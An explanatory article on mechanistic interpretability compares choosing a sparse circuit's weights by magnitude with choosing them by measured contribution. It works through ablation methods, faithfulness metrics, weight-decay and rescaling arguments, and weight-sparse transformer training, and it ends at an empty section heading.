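# Choosing the weights of a sparse interpretable subnetwork: magnitude or contribution

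## Selecting the weights behind a behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights through repeated small corrections, so no programmer can say what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. One common method is to take a single behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, and look for a small part of the network that produces it. Researchers must then decide which weights belong to that part. They can select the largest weights, which requires the least computation, or the weights that have the most effect on the network's output when the behaviour occurs. These two rules can select very different parts of the same network.

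### Weights, activations and circuits

A network consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit receives a list of input numbers, multiplies each of them by a learned number of its own, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a fixed function $f$ (one popular choice turns negative sums into zero). The learned multipliers are the *weights*. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*, and units in the next layer take it as one of their inputs. A unit with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ therefore outputs

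$$a = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n).$$

Weights are fixed after training, while the activations they multiply change with every input. A large weight has very little effect if those activations are always tiny.

The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. They combine attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of ordinary units that process each token separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results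 back to it.

Researchers select part of a network with a *mask*, a list that has a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. The remaining weights form a *subnetwork*. Its *density* is the fraction of weights kept and its *sparsity* is the fraction removed, so 90% sparsity means 10% density. A mask can also apply to *nodes*, meaning whole units or channels, in which case removing a node also removes every weight attached to it. Removing weights or nodes this way is called *pruning*. A *circuit* is a subnetwork proposed as the explanation of one behaviour.

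In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, then looked for the circuits behind 20 small tasks. In one task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One early MLP unit responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

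Small circuits are appealing partly because a person can check, say, nine edges by hand. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) also gives a combinatorial reason, which is that proving no smaller circuit would do requires testing every subset of the circuit's edges. A circuit of 13 edges has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets in all, while a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$ subsets, too many to ever test. Size is still only a stand-in for understanding, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a short list of parts can be hard to read. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI hopes that this sort of analysis will eventually help people oversee AI systems and notice unsafe behaviour early.

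### Three purposes of pruning

"Pruning" refers to three kinds of work with different aims, and much confusion about selection rules comes from applying results from one kind to another.

Engineers prune a model so that it needs less memory and computation. They want the smaller network to keep nearly all of the original's accuracy on everything the original could do. They do not care how it does so, and they can retrain the remaining weights afterwards.

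Researchers who study training use pruning to find a subnetwork that *trains* well. They reset the remaining weights to their values at or near the start of training, train the subnetwork alone, and check whether it matches the full network. If it does, they call it a lottery ticket. They use the final values of the weights only as a clue to which connections are worth keeping.

Interpretability researchers prune a network to explain one of its behaviours, and they leave the remaining weights at their trained values. The subnetwork should compute that behaviour the way the full network does, a property called *faithfulness*, but it may fail at everything else. For example, a circuit that closes quotation marks can explain that behaviour even though it is useless as a compressed language model.

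Pruning can preserve a network's accuracy without reducing the number of nodes in its circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned an image classifier to 70% sparsity in two ways: by the magnitude of the weights, and by Wanda, a rule that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of the input it receives. After retraining, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original with both rules. Zhang then searched, for each of 100 image classes, for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. In the unpruned model, a circuit held 15.0% of the nodes on average. This share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in four models pruned with Wanda, at 70% or 90% sparsity, and 2.12 points larger after magnitude pruning. The circuits did contain far fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% sparsity, but only because pruning had removed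 weights throughout the network. The experiments cover two closely related vision models, and the circuit sizes depend partly on how the circuits are extracted, but the results are a clear reason not to assume that a sparse network is a simple one.

### Magnitude and contribution

The *magnitude* of a weight is its absolute value, $|w|$. Computing it does not require running the network, and it does not depend on the input or the behaviour being studied.

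The *contribution* of a weight is the change in the network's output or loss, on stated data, that is due to the weight. The direct way to measure it is *ablation*: run the network once as it is and once with the weight removed, and compare. If $M(x)$ is the output on input $x$ and $M_{-w}(x)$ the output without the weight, the contribution to the output on that input is

$$c_w(x) = M(x) - M_{-w}(x).$$

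For a single unit that only sums its inputs, setting the weight to zero gives a contribution of $c_w(x) = w\,x$. This depends on the size of the weight, the size of the activation it multiplies, and the sign of their product. In a deep network, later layers may amplify, block or cancel the product, so the contribution can't be calculated from $w\,x$ alone.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, carried out this measurement on single weights in four small language models. They set one weight to zero, ran the original and the altered model over the same text, and recorded two things. At each token they took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. Over the whole text they took the rise in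 cross-entropy,

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{without } w} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}.$$

The effects on the loss ran from above $10^{-3}$ down to below $10^{-6}$, where they vanish into the noise of the measurement.

A researcher can calculate a weight's magnitude from the weight alone, but to measure its contribution must first choose the data, the quantity to measure, what to substitute for the removed parts, and whether to remove parts one at a time or together. More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a claim about what some part of a model does should specify the exact quantity it concerns and the exact intervention that would reveal it.

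One weight can take part in many circuits, so its contribution to closing quotation marks may be largely unrelated to its contribution to text at large. Even for a single task, changing the data can change which weights are selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, in which the model must repeat a token from earlier in the sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits from rare and common tokens contained different edges, but the edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits. A difference in which weights are selected is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying mechanisms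 differ.

A weight's effect on the output is different from its effect on the loss. Any change to the prediction, in either direction, increases the KL divergence from the original prediction. Removing a weight can raise or lower the loss, because some weights push the model towards the wrong token. A weight that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half has a large effect on the output but none on the average loss.

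The order of averaging also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the difference between the logits (raw scores) that the model gives the two names. Averaging these differences across sentences and then computing the percentage the circuit recovers gave substantially lower figures than computing the percentage for each sentence and then averaging.

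Removing part of a network requires choosing a value to put in its place. For a single weight, the natural choice is zero, which deletes one product from a sum. The choice is less obvious for a node. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over some reference data and the deviation from that mean on the current input, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. This makes the options easy to compare.

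| Kind of ablation | Value put in place of $a(x)$ | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$, from another input $x'$ | whatever differs between $x$ and $x'$ |

Resampling usually draws $x'$ from a matched prompt with a different correct answer. Researchers also call it activation patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for most activations. A unit whose output is normally around 7 may never output anything near zero. Zeroing it can put the later layers into a state that no real input produces, and the damage then reflects how unusual that state is as much as how important the unit is. Replacing the activation with its mean or a resampled value keeps the network closer to normal operation, but leaves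 in place everything that is constant across the data.

Miller and colleagues use a toy transformer to show that the choice of ablation can decide what belongs to a circuit. They knew in advance how the model worked because its weights were compiled from a written program. The program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so it places the connection in the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, which changes nothing, so it leaves the connection out. Both are correct answers to different questions, since only zero ablation counts working out the position as part of the task.

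Gao and colleagues replace removed nodes with their mean over the whole pretraining data instead of patching between paired prompts, because patching can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair. Patching therefore leaves the name intact, and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it to the end of the text. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search finds that part. In early trials, they also found that patching made good scores much easier to get and that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying to read.

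The choice of replacement value affects the size of a circuit. In a replication of Gao and colleagues' method on models trained on simple stories, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. This need not hold for other models, because Gao and colleagues designed their architecture to make zero a meaningful value in the residual stream, and many models lack that feature. The replacement value also affects how well a given circuit scores. The original evaluation of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small replaced the removed nodes with means, and the circuit recovered 87% of the margin between the two names. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower figures when they used resampled values instead.

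The contributions of individual components do not simply add up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name, and the normal margin between the right and the wrong name is 2.57. Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads, which do little in the intact model, take over. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Testing heads one at a time would therefore underrate the main heads, because the backups compensate for their loss, and also the backups, because they do little while the main heads are in place.

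For two parts $u$ and $v$, with $\Delta$ for the effect of removal, the discrepancy is

$$I_{uv} = \Delta_{\{u,v\}} - \Delta_u - \Delta_v.$$

When $I_{uv}$ is zero, the effects of removing each part alone determine the effect of removing both. $I_{uv}$ is large when the parts are backups for each other, because either can compensate for the other's removal. Two parts that push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts each look important alone, but removing both changes nothing. If the effects keep their signs, they cancel in the sum and $I_{uv}$ is zero. If one records only their sizes, they don't cancel, and the sum differs greatly from the effect of removing both. Larger groups have their own interaction terms. Testing $n$ parts singly takes $n$ altered runs, testing all pairs takes $n(n-1)/2$, and testing all combinations takes $2^n$, so practical methods use estimates.

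### Sufficiency and necessity

A selected circuit is *sufficient* if it performs the task when everything outside it is ablated, and *necessary* if the network fails at the task when only the circuit is ablated. Gao and colleagues tested both. Their search accepted a circuit only if it reached a target loss on the task, normally 0.15, with every other node frozen at its mean activation. They then ablated only the circuit's few nodes, and performance collapsed.

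Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If either of two parts, A or B, can produce an output (an OR gate), then A is sufficient but not necessary. If the output needs both (an AND gate), then A is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that running only one kind of test will miss parts of the circuit. Backup heads act roughly like an OR gate, but they usually compensate for only part of what is lost when the main head is removed.

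Necessity also needs a point of comparison, because removing *any* sizeable piece of a network tends to hurt it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit $S$ with a random set $R$ from outside it, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLPs:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the full network}}.$$

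A positive value means that removing the circuit lowers performance more than removing an equal amount of the rest of the model, but the circuit may still not be specific to the task. Using one common method for finding circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' circuits. Most of the selected parts were ones that every task needed.

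The full network is sufficient for everything it does, so sufficiency is informative only if the circuit is small and the test keeps exactly what the researcher selected. In many studies, researchers select particular edges but keep every outgoing edge of the nodes involved when they test the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts evidence as strong only if restoring the circuit's activations restores the behaviour, ablating them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all three results carry over to new examples.

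### An example with four weights

The selection rules can select different weights even in a single unit with four weights. The unit in this example has no function $f$ and just adds up its products. Its inputs all depend on one signal $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The signal can stand for the fact the behaviour depends on, such as whether an opening quote is double or single.

| | Weight | Input | Contribution to the output |
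|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3.0 | $0.1\,s$ | $0.3\,s$ |
| $w_2$ | 0.4 | $5\,s$ | $2.0\,s$ |
| $w_3$ | 1.0 | $4\,s$ | $4.0\,s$ |
| $w_4$ | −0.8 | $5\,s$ | $-4.0\,s$ |

The output is the sum of the last column, $y = 2.3\,s$. The third and fourth contributions cancel.

A mask $m = (m_1, m_2, m_3, m_4)$ of zeros and ones keeps some of the weights and sets the others to zero. With $c = (0.3,\ 2.0,\ 4.0,\ -4.0)$, the subnetwork outputs $(m_1c_1 + m_2c_2 + m_3c_3 + m_4c_4)\,s$. Its error is the squared distance from the full output, averaged over the two values of $s$. Since $s^2 = 1$ in both cases, the average reduces to

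$$E(m) = \left(2.3 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i c_i\right)^2.$$

Keeping all four weights gives an error of 0, and keeping none gives $2.3^2 = 5.29$.

The data here are the two equally frequent values of $s$, and the quantity is the output. The replacement is zero, which is also the mean here because every input averages to zero over the two values of $s$. Resampling from the opposite value of $s$ would flip the sign of a contribution instead of deleting it, and so change the output by twice as much. The error is measured for a whole mask at once, so it accounts for weights that cancel. There are only $2^4 = 16$ masks, few enough to compare any selection with every alternative.

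## Ranking weights by magnitude

To select weights by magnitude, a researcher sorts them by absolute value and keeps the top fraction. If $\tau$ is the absolute value of the smallest weight that makes the cut, the mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |w_i| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2020) traces magnitude ranking to Chauvin and to Hanson and Pratt, who used it in the late 1980s. The method is fast because it doesn't require data or running the network. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024), Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues timed it on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Scoring every weight by magnitude took 1.4 milliseconds, while a score that uses second derivatives of the loss took 31 milliseconds with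 one image and 675 with a batch of 128.

In the four-weight example, the order by magnitude is $w_1$ (3.0), $w_3$ (1.0), $w_4$ (0.8), $w_2$ (0.4). The full unit outputs $2.3\,s$. Keeping the top two weights gives $4.3\,s$, so the error is $(2.3-4.3)^2 = 4.0$. Keeping three adds $w_4$, which cancels the contribution of $w_3$. The output drops to $0.3\,s$ and the error is again 4.0, not much better than the 5.29 from keeping no weights. The largest weight, $w_1$, has such a small input that it contributes only $0.3\,s$, while $w_2$ contributes $2.0\,s$ but is removed first.

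### Which weights compete with one another

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) defines two standard ways to prune by magnitude. Global pruning ranks all the weights in the network together and removes the smallest, while layerwise pruning ranks each layer's weights separately and removes the smallest in each layer.

A global threshold allows each layer to have a different density without a separate target for each one. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) uses a global threshold for this reason. However, it treats a weight of 0.1 as equally important in every layer, even though the scale of the weights can differ a lot between layers. Common initialisation schemes draw a unit's weights with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. That is 0.016 for a unit with 4,096 inputs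 and 0.125 for one with 64. If the weights follow a bell curve, a global threshold of 0.05 keeps about 1 in 700 weights in the wide layer and 69% in the narrow one. Training changes these scales but does not necessarily equalise them, and in the worst case a global threshold removes a whole layer.

Giving every matrix the same density prevents this, but it assumes that every matrix needs to keep the same share of its weights. That is an odd assumption for a circuit. The quotation-mark circuit described earlier runs through one early MLP layer and one later attention head, so keeping the same fraction of every matrix would include many weights unrelated to it.

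The proportion of weights pruned from each layer strongly affects the results. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020) point out in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* that plain magnitude pruning matches the best methods of the time with carefully chosen layer densities. They replace the hand-chosen densities with a score that rescales each weight's magnitude to reflect how much its removal distorts the model's output, and rank the scores globally. The score beat the popular ways of setting layer densities on several image classification tasks. Which weights are best ranked together also depends on what happens after pruning. When the experimenters reset the surviving weights to earlier values and retrained them, the strongest competing scheme overall did worse than simple global magnitude ranking.

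A third option is to rank each unit's incoming weights separately, which guarantees that every unit keeps some inputs. None of these choices helps in the four-weight example, because changing the comparison group can move the cutoff, but $w_1$ still ranks above $w_2$ in any list that contains both.

### Why a large weight tends to matter

The best argument for magnitude comes from the way people train networks. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. In its classical form, weight decay is an L2 penalty, a charge on the squared size of the weights. With $D$ for the loss on the training data and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, training then minimises

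$$D(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

Suppose training has reached a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer change this total. Its derivative with respect to each weight is then zero:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} + \lambda w_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda w_i.$$

Removing the weight changes it by $-w_i$. To a first approximation, the change in the data loss is this change times the derivative:

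$$\Delta D_i \approx -w_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = \lambda w_i^2.$$

The estimate is never negative, and it ranks the weights exactly as $|w_i|$ does. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, it gives $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ for a weight of 0.5 and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for a weight of 0.1. Intuitively, the penalty always pulls a weight towards zero, so a weight can stay large only if the data pull it equally hard the other way, and its size therefore measures the strength of that opposing pull.

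*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) derives this result while correcting an easy mistake. Many first-order scores multiply each weight by the gradient of the whole training loss, including the penalty. That gradient is zero at a stationary point, so every weight gets a score of zero. Subtracting the penalty from the loss first gives a score of $\lambda w_i^2$, which ranks the weights by magnitude. This estimate still ignores the curvature of the loss, and accounting for curvature preserves the ranking only in special cases, such as the one in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) where a curvature-based score reduces to the squared weight.

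For interpretability, the main limitation is that $D$ is an average over all the training data. Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of the data. Write $\Delta_B$ for the first-order estimate on those examples and $\Delta_R$ for the estimate on the rest. Then

$$\lambda w_i^2 = p\,\Delta_B + (1-p)\,\Delta_R.$$

Magnitude determines the sum but not how much of it comes from the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000, and removing a weight that serves only this behaviour would raise the loss there by 0.01, or $10^{-6}$ averaged over all tokens. Removing a second, general-purpose weight would raise the loss by $10^{-5}$ on every token. The general-purpose weight is then about 3.2 times larger, even though removing the specialised one raises the loss on the behaviour 1,000 times more. $\Delta_B$ can even be negative while the sum is positive, in which case the weight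 is large but makes the behaviour worse.

The same is true of the four-weight unit. If an L2 penalty had left $w_1$ at 3.0 and $w_2$ at 0.4, the argument would make $w_1$ about 56 times as important as $w_2$. That difference would have to come from other training examples, on which the first input is much stronger, because $w_1$ contributes almost nothing on the signal $s$.

Experiments by Good and colleagues show that an average can hide pruning's uneven effects across classes. They trained 30 image classifiers for each combination of model and dataset, removed between half and 98% of the weights, and retrained the rest. With enough pruning, the classes that a model already recognised less well than average fell further behind, even though every class had the same number of examples. The effect was stronger for harder tasks and simpler models. Moderate pruning narrowed the gap. Because the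 networks were retrained after pruning, these results concern what a pruned network can relearn and don't identify the weights each class used beforehand.

### Where the argument weakens

Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight and applies weight decay separately, outside the loss. This is *decoupled* weight decay. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, show that the separation changes nothing for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where the update is identical to one step on the L2-penalised loss. In AdamW it does make a difference. With learning rate $\eta$, each step is

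$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $g_i$ is a running average of the gradient of the data loss, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the weight has stopped moving, then $g_i = -\lambda w_i(\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon)$, and the first-order estimate becomes

$$\Delta D_i \approx \lambda w_i^2\,(\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon).$$

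The extra factor is roughly the typical size of the weight's gradient, and it can reverse the ranking. For example, a weight of 0.1 whose gradients are typically 0.01 gets an estimate 2.5 times higher than a weight of 0.2 whose gradients are typically 0.001.

When every step uses all the training data, the gradients have no noise. For this setting, Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges (under mild conditions on its step sizes and averaging), it reaches a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimising the data loss with no weight larger in magnitude than $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that limit is 10. At that point, a weight below the limit has a data gradient of exactly zero, so its first-order estimate is zero whether the weight is 0.01 or 5. Real training uses noisy gradients from small batches, so this is an extreme case,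 but it shows that the L2 argument doesn't automatically apply to AdamW.

The argument also assumes that training has converged. If the gradient of the penalised loss is still $r_i$ when training stops, the estimate is $-w_i r_i + \lambda w_i^2$, and the first term is larger in magnitude than the second when $|r_i|$ exceeds $\lambda|w_i|$. For a weight of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, any gradient larger than 0.00005 in magnitude is enough. This is typically the case for language models. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) describes them as under-trained, because they see each piece of text about once, and reports that weight decay does not regularise them but has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

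Normalisation causes a further problem. Many networks, image classifiers especially, rescale the outputs of a layer to a standard size before passing them on. Doubling all of the layer's weights then has no effect, as *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) notes. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives the consequence for the gradient, which is that it must be perpendicular to the weights:

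$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

The first-order estimates for such a group of weights therefore add up to zero. At the stationary point assumed in the L2 argument, they would add up to $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, which is positive, so these weights never reach that point. Their overall size settles where growth from gradient steps balances shrinkage from decay. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) finds that the ratio of gradient size to weight size then approaches $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$ in every normalised layer. The size of a layer's weights thus depends on the learning rate and the decay strength, which is a good reason not to compare magnitudes between such layers.

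### Rescaling changes the ranking but not the function

The main objection to magnitude does not depend on how training went. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,z) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to the sum) by $c$ also multiplies its activation by $c$. If the unit's outgoing weights are then divided by $c$, the next layer receives the same input as before. The network computes the same function on every input, but its weights have different magnitudes. Choosing a different $c$ for each unit can move many weights above or below any threshold.

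In the four-weight example, multiplying the first input by 50 (to $5\,s$) and dividing $w_1$ by 50 (from 3.0 to 0.06) leaves the contribution at $0.3\,s$. This is equivalent to recording the same measurement in a unit one-fiftieth the size. But $w_1$ is now the smallest of the four weights instead of the largest, so the selections change.

| Weights kept | Original selection | Output | Error | Selection after rescaling | Output | Error |
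|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_1$ | $0.3\,s$ | 4.00 | $w_3$ | $4.0\,s$ | 2.89 |
| 2 | $w_1, w_3$ | $4.3\,s$ | 4.00 | $w_3, w_4$ | $0$ | 5.29 |
| 3 | $w_1, w_3, w_4$ | $0.3\,s$ | 4.00 | $w_3, w_4, w_2$ | $2.0\,s$ | 0.09 |

Keeping three weights reduces the error from 4.00 to 0.09, but keeping two raises it to 5.29, which is as bad as keeping none. The full unit computes the same thing in every case.

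Gonon and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They removed 40% of its weights by magnitude, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained them. They then repeated the procedure but randomly rescaled the trained network just before pruning. Pruning by magnitude now produced a different mask, and the accuracy after retraining dropped sharply. The new mask caused the drop, because the rescaling did not change the trained network's function and the reset discarded the rescaled values.

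For comparison they used a score that rescaling can't affect. It follows every path through the network that uses a given weight, multiplies the absolute values of all the weights along the path, and adds up the products:

$$\text{path magnitude}(w_i) = \sum_{\text{paths } p \,\ni\, i}\;\prod_{j \in p} |w_j|.$$

A path through a unit uses one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. Path magnitude selected the same mask with and without the rescaling, and accuracy did not drop. Path magnitude still uses no data, so it can't identify the weights responsible for one behaviour any better than ordinary magnitude can.

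Ranking units by the variance of their activations has the same problem as ranking weights by magnitude. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder the units, because scaling a unit's activations by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights gives a score that stays fixed, because rescaling divides that squared size by $c^2$. Rescaling doesn't affect ablation either, because ablation compares the network's outputs, which stay the same.

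The exact identity holds for ReLU and similar functions, but not for the smoother GELU function that many transformers use in their MLPs. Attention heads have an equivalent symmetry. A standard head computes how much to attend to each position by multiplying *queries* by *keys*, two vectors that it computes from the residual stream. Making all the query weights ten times larger and all the key weights ten times smaller leaves every product unchanged.

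Normalisation layers add another choice of scale. After bringing its input to a standard size, such a layer usually multiplies each channel $i$ by a learned scale $\gamma_i$, and a weight matrix $W$ then reads the result. One can fold the scales into the matrix by setting

$$W'_{ij} = \gamma_i W_{ij},$$

where $i$ is the input channel and $j$ the receiving unit. The function stays the same, but the ranking may not. If two channels have scales of 0.2 and 3, weights of 2.0 and 0.5 become 0.4 and 1.5. Interpretability researchers do this routinely. The documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, from a software library for studying transformers, lists it among the library's standard transformations. *further comments*, a set of notes on the same software, explains that the library folds the scales by default when it loads a trained model. Two people who rank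 the weights of the same model can therefore get different masks if one uses the library and the other reads the original file. The folded weights are the better choice, since the next layer only ever uses the product.

Defenders of magnitude have a good reply to all this, which is that nobody rescales a network at random before studying it, and that weight decay favours one particular scale. Let $A$ be the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights and $B$ the sum of its squared outgoing weights. After rescaling by $c$, the unit's share of the L2 penalty is proportional to

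$$c^2 A + \frac{B}{c^2}.$$

In any network that solves the penalised training problem, a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size. If the sizes differed, rescaling the weights could lower the penalty without changing the data loss, so the network would not be at a minimum. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this result the neural balance theorem.

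Part of the balance can also arise without weight decay. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that training with infinitely small steps keeps the difference $A - B$ constant for each unit, so a network that starts out balanced stays balanced. According to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the noise in ordinary SGD shrinks any imbalance, and an L2 penalty makes it shrink faster, although the balance is only approximate. The ResNet-18 experiment is consistent with this, since without the artificial rescaling, magnitude and path magnitude gave the same final accuracy when between 10% and 80% of the weights were removed.

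So rescaling is a weaker objection to the magnitudes that training produces than to magnitude in principle. But exact balance needs the same finished, L2-penalised training as the earlier argument, which AdamW does not provide. Balance also fixes only the ratio between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, not how strongly the unit responds on the inputs of interest. Nor can it fix the scale of the raw data, which have no incoming weights to balance. If the first input in the example is a measurement, the unit of measurement determines whether $w_1$ ranks first or last.

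### Magnitude as a rule during training

In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the training procedure applies the magnitude rule after every step, so the model learns under that constraint instead of having its small weights removed after training. Their ICML 2026 summary describes the result as a network with many more neurons but far fewer connections per neuron.

At each training step, AdamW first updates all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, including the token embeddings and biases. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

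A weight that the rule has set to zero can return. Gao and colleagues leave the gradients and AdamW's running averages dense, meaning that the optimiser keeps computing them for every weight, including those at zero. At the next step, AdamW moves such a weight from zero to

$$-\eta\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

If this single step makes the weight larger in magnitude than one of the weights currently kept, it replaces that weight. Otherwise it goes back to zero. The weight can't grow over several steps because each cut resets it to zero, but its gradient average does build up if the gradients keep pointing in the same direction. The procedure therefore uses magnitude to choose among the surviving weights, and gradients to decide which of the zeroed weights can return.

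The rest of the procedure mostly keeps training stable. The number of nonzero weights, known as the $L_0$ norm, falls linearly from the full count to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. As it falls, the learning rate rises in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. The gradual schedule brought no benefit without this adjustment. Capping the size of the gradients was also essential.

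As an exception to the magnitude rule, the procedure does not remove a weight if that would leave a neuron or an attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. This prevents units from losing all their connections. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use this minimum again, because it makes the loss worse, its effect on interpretability is unclear, and it may preserve neurons that the model would otherwise have stopped using.

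The architecture avoids some of the scale problems described above. The models normalise inputs by dividing by their overall size, without subtracting the mean, so the learned scales can be folded into the neighbouring matrices without turning any zeros into nonzero weights. Comparing weights only within one matrix also prevents differences in scale between matrices from affecting which weights are cut.

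Gao and colleagues compared the magnitude rule with an $L_0$ penalty, which learns how likely each weight is to be switched on and penalizes the model for the weights it is likely to use. They changed the method's starting point and set a lower limit on the penalty to stop the model from switching off all of its weights. On a small language-modelling task, the adapted method still had a slightly higher loss than the magnitude rule at every sparsity level. They compared only the loss, so the results don't show which method gives circuits that are easier to understand.

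The sparse models did have simpler circuits, about 16 times smaller on average over the 20 tasks than those of dense models with about the same loss on the Python code used for training. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser also reduces its ability, unless there are more weights in total to choose from.

This does not make magnitude a good guide to which weights serve a particular task. The rule works during training even when magnitude is a poor estimate of contribution, because a model that loses a useful connection can strengthen others or bring the lost one back. A finished model cannot adapt this way. Gao and colleagues therefore use magnitude only to decide which weights a model may have, and find the circuit for each task with a learned mask over nodes. Most connections of the quotation-mark circuit's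 main components survived the magnitude rule but play no part in that task.

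## Ranking weights by magnitude and input together

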